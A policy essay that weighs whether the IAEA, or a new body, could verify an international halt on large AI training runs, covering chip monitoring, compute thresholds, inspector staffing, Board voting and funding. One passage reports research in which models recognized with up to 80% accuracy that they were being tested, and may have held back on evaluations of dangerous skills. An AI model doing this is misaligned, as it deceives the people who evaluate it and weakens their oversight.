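1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. They start from one saved copy and repeat the training up to the next, using the declared code and data on computers that both sides trust.
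4. If their result is close enough to the developer's next copy, the declaration is probably true.

Nuclear inspectors similarly measure a sample of items instead of every item. But a developer might be able to forge the saved copies, and researchers are still working on tests that would detect the forgeries.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, and that each complete layer could verify compliance on its own. They also expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips several times. If the features in existing chips proved too weak, states could replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. They could instead add taps and sensors to existing chips, but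 accurate monitoring might require making and installing one device per chip, or millions in total.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The table shows some of the most relevant to a halt.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Count chips and examine equipment | Ready |
| Trade data analysis | Trace chip shipments and smuggling routes | Ready |
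| Power monitoring | Detect large clusters at work | Ready for rough detection only |
| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks by software | Estimate where a chip is from the delay in its replies | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Count the FLOP a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Confirm that a run took place as declared | Needs research |
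| Joint approval | Stop a run from starting until several parties have signed | Speculative |

The mechanisms at the top of the table find and count chips. Those further down verify or control what chips do, and they are much less ready for use. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, for example, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their jobs. Ansari expects on-chip metering and proof of training to take six to eight years or more to come into wide use, including about four years to spread after development.

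A halt that began in the next few years would therefore have to rely on people more than on new hardware. Inspectors would have to stay in the largest data centres. Operators would have to switch off chips that nobody could check, so the world would lose more ordinary AI services if inspectors could verify less.

### Why would the limit go out of date?

The critical mass of plutonium, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, depends on its density, shape and surroundings, but the physics behind it does not change. Bomb designers need less plutonium if they compress it more strongly. In the 1990s, two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should lower its figure from 8 kg to about 1 kg. But no design can turn a few grams into a nuclear bomb, and the IAEA has used the 8 kg figure for decades.

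Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. If that continued during a halt, abilities that take 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after a little more than four. At that point, someone with sixteen chips, few enough that they don't have to be registered, could train a model with those abilities in 18 days. If the inspectorate kept lowering its limits in response, it would eventually have to monitor home computers.

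Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

Even without better algorithms, developers can get around a fixed limit. Ansari describes how they can use a large model to train a smaller one, or adapt an existing model with less than 1% of its original training compute. They can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. MIRI's separate limit for existing models would restrict some of this, but the draft does not count extra computing during answering as training.

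A developer might also hide a large training run by splitting it into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training could in theory have been disguised as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. If someone removes plutonium in small amounts, the losses still add up to a shortage in the accounts, but inspectors of AI training would have to recognize that the separate runs belonged to the same model.

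### Does it matter that nobody can measure what a model can do?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the IAEA model lacks a foundation when applied to AI, because nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and analyse uranium but there is no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do. A model that passes a test of a dangerous skill has that skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. Rost cites research in which models recognized with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. Judging a very capable AI system may also require abilities close to its own, a problem that inspectors do not face when they count centrifuges.

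This is a serious problem for most proposals for an IAEA for AI, because the proposed agencies would test models and decide whether they were safe. It is a smaller problem for a halt, because inspectors would have to show that nobody had carried out a training run above the limit, and chips, electricity and running time are physical quantities. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

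The IAEA also relies on a substitute, checking the material a country would need for a bomb rather than the skill of its bomb designers. This works well because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without that material. Compute is a weaker substitute because developers need less and less of it for the same result.

So the reply answers most of the objection, but a halt organization would still have to make some judgments about what models can do. It would need to know which abilities were dangerous in order to revise the thresholds. It would also need somebody to test the models in order to use its power to pause permitted runs.

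Another difficulty would be that people could use models from before the halt for prohibited AI research. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, so inspectors would now have more reason to monitor how people use them. Inspectors could tell from the usual compute records that a model was running, but not what kind of research people were using it for.

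### The Iran deal's rule on computer models

The IAEA has already dealt with a ban on one use of computers. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Section T of the deal's first annex contained this promise and also covered equipment such as special detonation systems and high-speed cameras. The deal included the promise because of Iran's past work. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out such modelling before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

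Governments soon disagreed about whether the IAEA could verify Section T of the Iran deal. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, told Reuters that the agency's tools for doing so were limited. Iran had agreed in other parts of the deal to make declarations or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that the section was outside the agency's mandate, while the United States wanted the agency to verify it, including at military sites if necessary. Amano asked the parties to clarify the matter. That November, the agency reported that it was monitoring Iran's commitments under Section T, but did not explain how inspectors would detect a computer model.

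Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem. Even with a right to enter any building, inspectors could easily miss a program that its owner can run on ordinary computers and delete. Much of what the IAEA knew about Iran's earlier modelling came from other governments.

A ban on large training runs would be much easier to verify than Section T, because a developer needs a large number of specialized chips to break it. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are more like Section T, because the research also needs little equipment. Inspectors would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviewing many of them might be practical. But the treaty would have to state what researchers must declare and whom inspectors may question, or the parties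 could repeat the argument over Section T.

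## Would the IAEA's staff and inspection culture transfer?

IAEA inspectors know how to check a government's declarations, and much of that skill would carry over to data centres. But few of them know how AI chips work or how developers train a model, so a halt organization would have to find most of its technical specialists elsewhere. Some of the agency's habits would also be valuable in an AI halt, but others helped Iraq hide a nuclear weapons programme.

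### Who are the inspectors?

The agency has a core group of only about 275 inspectors to monitor the world's nuclear material. The whole Department of Safeguards had around 870 people from nearly 100 countries in October 2022, according to the IAEA. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, perhaps because it includes people who inspect only occasionally.

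IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to the agency. They spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports. That is about 50 days for each inspector, or an average of 38 inspectors in the field each day.

Until remote checks on chips are reliable, an AI halt would require inspectors to stay in the largest data centres. Keeping two on duty at each one around the clock takes six people a day in eight-hour shifts, so the IAEA's entire field effort in 2023 would have covered about six data centres. Cameras could replace some of the night shifts, but the agency would still need many more inspectors than it has.

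Most inspectors come from the nuclear field. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a job notice, requires a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialization relevant to nuclear technology. It does not list computer science. Applicants also need at least five years' relevant experience and some knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle.

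New inspectors then train for six months. An inspector in the IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards* (2017) said the course took about four months at the time. The agency published the 2025 notice in April, and the successful applicants were due to finish training in August 2026. Recruiting and training an inspector therefore takes about 16 months, even when the course and the teachers already exist. A halt organization would have to start recruiting well before its treaty took effect.

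### What would a halt organization have to hire?

The work falls into parts that need quite different people.

| Task | Who could help at the IAEA | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count, seal and film chips | Inspectors, seal and camera engineers | Hardly anyone, after some retraining |
| Compare declarations with records | Inspectors who audit nuclear accounts | Machine-learning engineers who can read the logs of a training run |
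| Check data-centre designs | Inspectors who check nuclear plant designs | Specialists in power supply, cooling and computer networks |
| Test whether an owner has tampered with a chip | Engineers who protect the agency's own equipment | Chip designers and security researchers |
| Repeat part of a training run | Nobody | Machine-learning engineers |
| Look for hidden clusters | Satellite, trade and open-source analysts | Experts on the chip supply chain |

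Only the first task needs little outside expertise. A retrained nuclear inspector could also learn to recognize a suspicious gap in a data centre's records. Working out whether a developer forged the saved copies of a model is a research problem, and six months of training would not prepare a nuclear chemist to solve it.

A halt organization would probably have more specialists than inspectors. At the IAEA, roughly 600 people in the Department of Safeguards analyse samples, build instruments and run computer systems to support the 275 inspectors who go into the field. With similar proportions, a halt organization would need about two specialists for every inspector, and nearly all its laboratory staff would be new.

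The IAEA is short of people who understand AI. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities for which the Department of Safeguards needs outside help. One is to improve its staff's knowledge of information technology, including machine learning. The department also wants to attract recruits from technology and other fields with no traditional link to safeguards. It plans to use AI to make nuclear inspections more efficient, which should give it more AI expertise in a few years. But using AI to sort satellite images does not teach an analyst how to detect a secret training run.

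Pay would make it harder to recruit staff, especially machine-learning and chip specialists. An inspector at the P3 grade in Vienna earns roughly $100,000 a year after tax. Leading AI companies have advertised base salaries of more than $300,000 for experienced engineers, and they also grant shares that can be worth more than the salary. The gap is smaller for electrical engineers and auditors.

Governments have nevertheless hired such people for less than the market rate. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 and has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will accept lower pay for work they consider important. A halt would also end many of the best-paid jobs in AI, since companies would no longer need teams to train larger models.

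Those recruits would have conflicts of interest, since many would have friends and shares in the companies they inspected, and some would hope to return if the halt ended. IAEA inspectors start on three-year contracts, and under the agency's rotation policy most cannot expect to stay for a whole career. This turnover brings recent industry experience into nuclear inspection, but in AI it would send people who had seen a company's code and data back into the job market every few years. A halt organization might need longer contracts and a paid waiting period before its inspectors could join a developer.

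Governments would also have a say in who inspected them. The IAEA's Board has to approve new inspectors, and each state can reject individuals. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced specialists in uranium enrichment. If the United States and China had the same right under a halt, each could reject the few people best able to spot a violation.

### How inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme

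Safeguards culture is the shared assumptions and habits that shape how IAEA inspectors and managers do their work. The main study of it is the book *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (2022), by Trevor Findlay of the University of Melbourne. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay 2021), a paper drawn from the book, uses a theory that divides an organization's culture into three levels. Artefacts are the visible products, such as treaties, plans and procedures. Espoused values are the principles that people in the organization profess. Underlying assumptions are what they take for granted, often without noticing, and are the hardest to study or change.

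Iraq showed how far the assumptions could depart from the rules. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, where the declared material was present. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also built a complete second set of nuclear facilities, which Findlay's *Pursuit* article "Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections" (2022) describes as separate from the declared ones but close to them. Some of the secret work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

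The standard safeguards agreement covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the state had declared it, and allowed special inspections. South Africa had proposed limiting safeguards to declared material in the early 1970s, but the other negotiators rejected this because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration. Yet when the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she found that even colleagues in its legal office assumed that safeguards concerned only declared material. Findlay reports that Myron Kratzer, an American who had helped negotiate the agreement, later asked Rockwood what people hadn't understood about the word "all".

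Nobody involved has fully explained how this happened, but several causes are clear. Rudolf Rometsch, who led the Department of Safeguards from 1969 to 1978, recalled that the 1970 negotiations left a "dogma" against looking for secret sites. Governments in effect nominated the inspectors, who were not chosen for investigative skill. Many were engineers who preferred measuring the material in front of them to speculating about what might be elsewhere. They could not officially use press reports or intelligence. So the agency did not look harder at Iraq after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, or after newspapers reported that Iraq was smuggling nuclear equipment.

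Past success added to the problem, because there had never been a major deliberate violation. The agency also mistakenly expected a secret programme to use material taken from declared plants, where checks would expose it, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's book by John Carlson, the former head of Australia's safeguards office. The agency hoped that national intelligence agencies would discover and report anything else.

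Inspectors of AI chips could easily make the same mistake. They might assume that any secret cluster would use chips missing from a declared data centre, when a government could build one from chips that were never registered. If the inspectors found every declared chip in place each year, they would have little reason to doubt the system until it failed.

Culture was only one cause. An inspector who became suspicious of Tuwaitha in 1989 could have done little about it, because routine access ended at agreed points, the agency did not use satellite images, and the Board might not have supported a special inspection. These limits reflected member states' wish for a modest inspectorate. A new organization with the same limits might well have developed the same habits.

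### How far did the habits change?

The failure led to the reforms that Findlay and others call a revolution in safeguards. The agency began to collect environmental samples, buy satellite images and make systematic use of press reports and intelligence. The Additional Protocol gave it wider access. Analysts, who had judged each facility separately, began to work out every route a state might take to obtain material for a bomb and what signs each route would leave. The agency also trained inspectors better and questioned them more thoroughly after inspections, as Findlay explained at a book launch described in VCDNP's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (2023).

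The first results came in 1992, a year after the discoveries in Iraq, when inspectors refused to accept North Korea's account of its plutonium. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. The same department that had ignored undeclared material for decades was now searching for it. The 2025 job notice lists confirming the absence of undeclared material among an inspector's ordinary duties.

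But the agency has not demanded a special inspection, its strongest legal tool, against a state's wishes since North Korea refused that one. It did not demand one even in Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused further access for years. The agency eventually concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011.

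Member states have also resisted some of the reforms. Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who studied the agency, found that they were deeply suspicious of its analysts' work. These analysts use their language skills and technical knowledge to gather information about a country's industry and research, which may be unrelated to its declared nuclear sites. A halt organization would need people to gather similar information about chip imports and power supplies, and could expect the same hostility.

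It is uncertain how much the underlying assumptions have changed. Findlay thinks today's safeguards culture, judged from outside, fits the agency's mission well. But he calls the culture's true assumptions "simply unknown", because identifying them would require a thorough staff survey. Carlson finds it surprising that the IAEA has never worked explicitly on its safeguards culture, although it gives governments detailed advice on culture in nuclear safety and security.

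The IAEA's 2026 plan includes a project, based on staff surveys, to improve the culture of the Department of Safeguards. Its stated aims are collaboration, communication and collegiality. Progress on these would not show whether inspectors are still too ready to believe a declaration, which is what the founders of a halt organization would most want to know before copying the agency's culture or relying on it.

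### Which habits would suit an AI halt?

Impartial reporting would be the most valuable habit to transfer, because neither the United States nor China would stop its own training runs based on reports from inspectors who deferred to the other. IAEA laboratories analyse dust from inspections without knowing where it came from, so an analyst cannot favour or punish a particular country. A halt organization could similarly hide a developer's name from the people who check its training records. The IAEA has also contradicted the United States, its most powerful member. In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

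The agency's careful record-keeping and protection of secrets would also help. Its inspectors write up each visit in a file that their successors can use. The standard safeguards agreement, as quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and its analysts handle sensitive information on a network with no outside connection. These precautions would need to be stricter for AI, because anyone with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately, while someone who stole the design of an enrichment plant would still have to build the plant.

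IAEA inspectors also have experience negotiating with reluctant hosts over what they may photograph, which rooms they may enter and what a company may hide from view. Engineers hired from AI companies would not have this experience, and the skill is difficult to teach from a manual.

The IAEA's most dangerous old habit is deference to states. Before 1991, some safeguards staff suspected that if they found a violation, governments or their own managers would press them to ignore it or delay announcing it. Findlay describes a lasting tension between the agency's independence and its deference to the states that fund it. Some deference is unavoidable, since inspectors need the host state's consent and can achieve nothing once expelled. But they would have to defer less under a halt, because violations could happen much faster.

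In the North Korean case, the IAEA requested a special inspection seven months after the mismatch in the plutonium became clear, which was quick by diplomatic standards. In that time, someone with 1,000 unwatched H100 chips could complete seven training runs large enough for MIRI's draft to prohibit. Delegates in Vienna also prefer to decide by consensus, which gives a suspected state plenty of time to object.

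Good rules could limit the damage. For example, a treaty could require inspectors to report a discrepancy within 48 hours, even if their managers objected to the timing. It could also make them spend a fixed share of their time on undeclared sites, so that checking declarations would not gradually take over the work, as it did at the IAEA.

### An agency that promotes technology

An AI halt would also conflict with the IAEA's task of promoting atomic energy. Röhrlich explains in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. Inspections helped make the spread of reactors acceptable, so the standard agreement requires inspectors to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development.

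An IAEA inspector and the manager of a power plant usually both want the accounts to balance and the plant to keep running. In a data centre that had trained frontier models, a halt inspector would be there to make sure that the most profitable work did not resume. An inspectorate used to sharing operators' goals might be slow to adjust to opposing them.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and policed nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate commission. Critics had complained for years that it put promotion first. The IAEA still does both, though in different departments. There is little evidence that this has made its inspectors lenient, and Findlay's paper explains the IAEA's failure in Iraq without citing its promotional role.

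The conflict would be more direct for AI. The IAEA has begun to promote nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres, and held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025. If its mandate were expanded to include AI verification, the Director General would be responsible for one part of the agency that encouraged technology companies to buy reactors and another that enforced a treaty reducing those companies' need for reactors.

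A halt organization might still have a modest promotional role, such as helping poorer countries use permitted models in medicine or farming. Its founders could put this work in a separate office and avoid judging the organization's success by how widely the technology spread.

### Does the culture come only with the institution?

People who favour expanding the IAEA's mandate could argue that an inspection culture cannot be copied. Much of it is unwritten staff knowledge, and Findlay thinks that its basic elements form in an organization's first years. In its own first years, the IAEA gave its inspectors little training and filed their reports carelessly. A new organization might repeat those mistakes at a time when they would do serious harm.

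But the IAEA might not pass on its culture to data centre inspectors, because most of them would be newcomers from technology companies, whichever organization employed them. According to Findlay, the agency already struggles to reconcile the separate cultures of its inspectors and analysts. A large group of computer engineers would add a third culture, and they might pick up the agency's deference to states as easily as its careful record-keeping.

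The careers of a few senior inspectors suggest that inspectors can take their experience to a new organization. Hans Blix led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, including the years when it missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 2000 he became head of UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in Iraq. Demetrius Perricos, who had worked at the IAEA for almost three decades, ran UNMOVIC's operations. After Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no evidence of renewed chemical or biological weapons programmes. American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion either.

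At UNMOVIC, Blix and Perricos brought experience of managing inspections, while specialists in each kind of weapon supplied the technical knowledge. A halt organization could combine IAEA veterans with computer engineers in the same way. But UNMOVIC had unusual advantages, because the Security Council had given it sweeping powers and American troops were gathering near Iraq's border.

The chemical-weapons body (OPCW) and the test-ban body (CTBTO) provide less evidence. Robert Floyd, who became head of the CTBTO in 2021, had previously run Australia's safeguards office. That office handles the country's obligations under the nuclear, chemical and test-ban treaties together, which suggests that the three kinds of work have much in common. There seems to be no published count of ordinary IAEA inspectors who moved to either body. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years, so its inspection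 staff has turned over several times. Its routine inspections have continued throughout, which is evidence that an inspection culture does not depend on keeping the same people.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina built an inspectorate another way, by setting up a joint agency with a small permanent staff. It borrows inspectors from both governments and sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA inspects alongside them. The United States and China could use a similar arrangement, with experienced outsiders to train the mixed teams and settle everyday disputes. But they would start with less trust than Brazil and Argentina, which had already begun visiting each other's nuclear sites in the 1980s.

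The IAEA could not lend many people. Its Department of Safeguards has a growing workload and a tight budget, and already relies on "cost-free experts" whom governments lend to it and pay. Lending 30 inspectors would remove more than a tenth of the core group. A halt organization would do better to borrow a few managers and instructors for its first years, and to hire inspectors whose contracts in Vienna have ended.

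Training for AI inspectors could start with the IAEA's introductory course. The agency's undated job notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* describes it as a series of courses and workshops on the nuclear fuel cycle, the agency's responsibilities and the skills an inspector needs. Instructors could replace the nuclear content with lessons on chips and data centres, and keep the exercises in auditing records and negotiating access. Trainees should also study Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while all its declared material was in place.

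## Who would control, fund and see inside each organization?

If the IAEA verified an AI halt, its 35-state Board could outvote the United States and China, which together owe almost half of the agency's budget. In the new body MIRI now proposes, those two countries would each have a veto and would at first pay the whole regular budget. Neither design gives a vote to Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

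### How would the IAEA's Board judge a violation?

Each June the IAEA's outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and in their regions. A country's conduct is not a criterion, and the Board designated Russia again in June 2026. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the EU called Russia's seat unacceptable because Russia had violated Ukraine's territory, but acknowledged that the decision rested on the Statute.

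The General Conference elects the Board's other members each September, half of them at a time. According to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), the latest eleven are Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. They join states elected until 2027, including Belgium, Chile, Jordan and Niger (IAEA, 2025). None of these countries has a leading developer of frontier models. This makes them fairly neutral judges of a dispute between the United States and China, but few of their diplomats could recognize a forged training record.

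Some IAEA members cannot sit on the Board because the Statute requires each Board member to belong to a regional group. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, counts 12 states without a group in September 2026.

Under Article VI of the Statute, each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Most other decisions need a simple majority, and abstentions do not count.

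If the IAEA's Board judged AI violations, a case would take the same route as a nuclear one, from the inspectors through the Director General and the Board to the UN Security Council. The United States or China could lose the Board's vote but veto any penalty in the Security Council, so the most likely result is a public finding without a penalty. The finding would still be useful because it would give the other power a widely accepted reason to stop complying or to impose its own sanctions.

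The accused country would probably challenge the procedure too. In June 2026, China joined Russia and Iran in disputing the legal validity of both the Board's agenda item on Iran and the Director General's report, according to *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026). China would probably be no more accepting of a report about its own data centres.

### Could Taiwan's nuclear arrangement cover chip factories?

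Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA grew out of American nuclear exports. The United States and Taiwan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1955, and American officials at first inspected what Taiwan received. According to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, the IAEA took over these inspections in 1964. In 1971 the People's Republic of China took Taiwan's place at the United Nations. According to NTI, Taiwan then ceased to be a party to the NPT but promised, in an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, to keep following its terms. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972) links this three-way agreement to the 1955 one.

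In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the inspections in the Additional Protocol. It did so through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator and the IAEA, which avoided the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

The present agreement covers nuclear material and equipment, so it could not be used for chip factories, but states could copy its form. The United States has no general right to inspect TSMC's factories, but it could demand one as a condition of supplying the American equipment and design software that the company needs. It could then transfer the right to a halt organization, as it transferred its nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Scher and colleagues also use the nuclear arrangement as a model, and would encourage Taiwan to declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and open to routine and short-notice inspections.

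Inspectors might not have to see TSMC's manufacturing methods. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out. MIRI cites that treaty's perimeter monitoring as a precedent for its proposed controls on chip production. Inspectors in Taiwan could similarly count the chips leaving a factory and track them to packaging plants and buyers.

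The politics would be harder than in the nuclear case. The United States acted as guarantor for nuclear inspections, and in 1988 American pressure ended a secret Taiwanese weapons programme after a senior scientist defected. Under a halt, the United States would itself be inspected, and China would not trust it to vouch for the factories that supply American companies. Taiwan would refuse to let Chinese officials into its most important industry. The obvious solution would be to use inspectors from other countries, whether they worked for the IAEA or for a new body.

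Taiwan would also care who supervised those inspectors. China has one of the 35 votes on the IAEA's Board, but it could veto any decision by MIRI's proposed technical body. Taiwan would have to open its factories to that body without having a vote in it, so it might demand a separate agreement that fixed the inspectors' rights in advance and that China could not change alone.

### Why did MIRI give up its central agency?

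MIRI's first draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency similar in design to the IAEA. Each party would have one vote in a Conference that would set policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that the Conference would elect by region.

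No member of this Council would have a veto. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so eight states could send inspectors into an American data centre over US objections. A majority could also change the compute thresholds if members failed to reach consensus within 24 hours.

According to a note in the draft, the reason to create a new agency is that AI has no existing international body, whereas nuclear energy had one at the time of the NPT. The note does not discuss expanding the IAEA's mandate instead.

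The November 2025 version has no Conference. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, must agree on every new policy and on the budget. They appoint the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body and can recall them. Other parties have no vote unless they join the Council, but the Council may invite them to its discussions and share sensitive information with them.

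The new version also leaves much of the verification to the two governments and their intelligence services, while the technical body coordinates, collects information and maintains the common rules.

Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. Because neither trusts the other, each must be able to check compliance to its own satisfaction. The structure is also meant to take as little autonomy as possible from either country and to avoid hampering their existing intelligence work. They add that a small Council can change the rules faster if a new algorithm makes a threshold obsolete. They cite as precedents the START and intermediate-range missile treaties, under which each side did its own verification.

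They also write that the Council emulates the Board of Governors. The resemblance is slight, since no member of the Board has a veto.

A serious weakness of the new structure is that either power could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, because the Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, only a large majority can stop an inspection. The Council would also have no neutral party to settle a dispute between its only two members, although MIRI's summary suggests that it could arbitrate disputes neutrally.

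The agreement's main protection is that a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may respond with trade restrictions or, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks. The Council reviews whether an attack was justified. Compliance would depend mostly on each side's own intelligence gathering and ability to retaliate, as it did in nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow.

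| | IAEA with a wider mandate | MIRI's first draft | MIRI's November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a violation? | Board of 35 states | Council of 15, which reports to a Conference of all parties | The United States and China |
| Could those two be outvoted? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What say do other parties have? | A vote in the General Conference and a chance of a Board seat | A vote in the Conference and a chance of a Council seat | None, unless they join the Council |
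| Who inspects? | International staff | International staff | International staff, with US and Chinese inspectors and intelligence |
| Who pays? | All members | All parties | Council members |

MIRI's change of mind weakens the case for expanding the IAEA's mandate. The IAEA's main attraction is its existing international inspectorate, which is independent of any one government, and MIRI's later draft depends much less on such an inspectorate. The United States and China also could not easily hold their vetoes within the IAEA, because its Director General answers to the whole Board.

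But the change also weakens a common argument for a new organization, which is that its founders could make it more independent than the IAEA. MIRI's technical body would be less independent, because two governments could overrule it, recall its head and cut off its funding. France or India might reasonably prefer the IAEA, where they would at least have a vote, and their consent matters because the halt has to cover them too.

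ControlAI, a campaign group in London, proposed another division of power in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*, which would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. An International AI Safety Commission would set limits and supervise compliance. A joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do advanced research for the member countries. An International AI Tribunal would decide disputes.

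A tribunal would stop Council members from judging themselves. But neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ, so they would probably resist a court with power over their AI programmes. Inspectors would also have to police GUARD, a laboratory that would probably become the most capable AI developer in the world and would belong to the same governments that employed the inspectors.

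### What would verification cost?

Nobody appears to have published a full estimate of what it would cost to verify an AI halt. The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million of this, or 39% of the operating budget. The agency hopes for another €51 million in voluntary contributions for verification work and equipment that the regular budget does not cover.

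The IAEA's regular verification budget comes to about €620,000 for each of its roughly 275 inspectors, including the laboratories, equipment and analysts that support them. A halt organization that kept two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 100 large data centres would need about 1,100 inspectors, if each worked 200 days a year. At the IAEA's cost per inspector, this would cost nearly €700 million a year, more than one and a half times the agency's entire regular budget.

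This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. AI engineers cost more than nuclear inspectors, but resident inspectors travel less, and reliable monitoring devices could replace many of them. The estimate also leaves out the cost of searching for hidden sites. Still, €700 million would buy only about 25,000 H100 chips, fewer than some data centres contain. The leading AI powers could afford that, but they might not pay on time.

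### Who would pay, and when?

The IAEA almost ran out of money in 2026. In June its Director General warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the Board. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) attributes the crisis to late payment by the wealthiest members. The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late.

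The only sanction for late payment is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears. A large contributor can therefore pressure the agency by withholding money for a long time without penalty. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reports that the United States had limited its funding for two weapons-verification agencies, even though the State Department had said that both directly advance US national security.

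Inflation adds to the problem because members kept the 2026 budget at the same number of euros as in 2025. This freeze cut €51 million from the proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 together. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, calculates that the draft 2027 budget amounts to another 3.8% cut.

The agency fills some gaps with voluntary contributions, but these let rich members choose what to support. For example, its nuclear security work receives €7.3 million from the regular budget in 2026 and needs €43 million from donors. If AI inspections depended on donors as heavily, each leading power might offer to pay only for inspections of the other.

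Adding AI verification to the regular budget would be unpopular. If members kept their present shares, those other than the United States and China would pay about €380 million a year on top of the roughly €240 million they pay now. Verification's share of the operating budget would rise from 39% to about three-quarters. The G-77 (2026) insists that the budget should treat the promotion of nuclear technology, safety and safeguards as equally important, so its members would surely object. The countries in the halt would probably have to cover the whole cost.

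A new organization would not necessarily have more reliable funding. Under MIRI's first draft, all parties would pay on a scale based on the UN's, but the UN also has trouble collecting what its members owe. Guterres warned in 2026 that unpaid contributions threatened it with "imminent financial collapse", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*.

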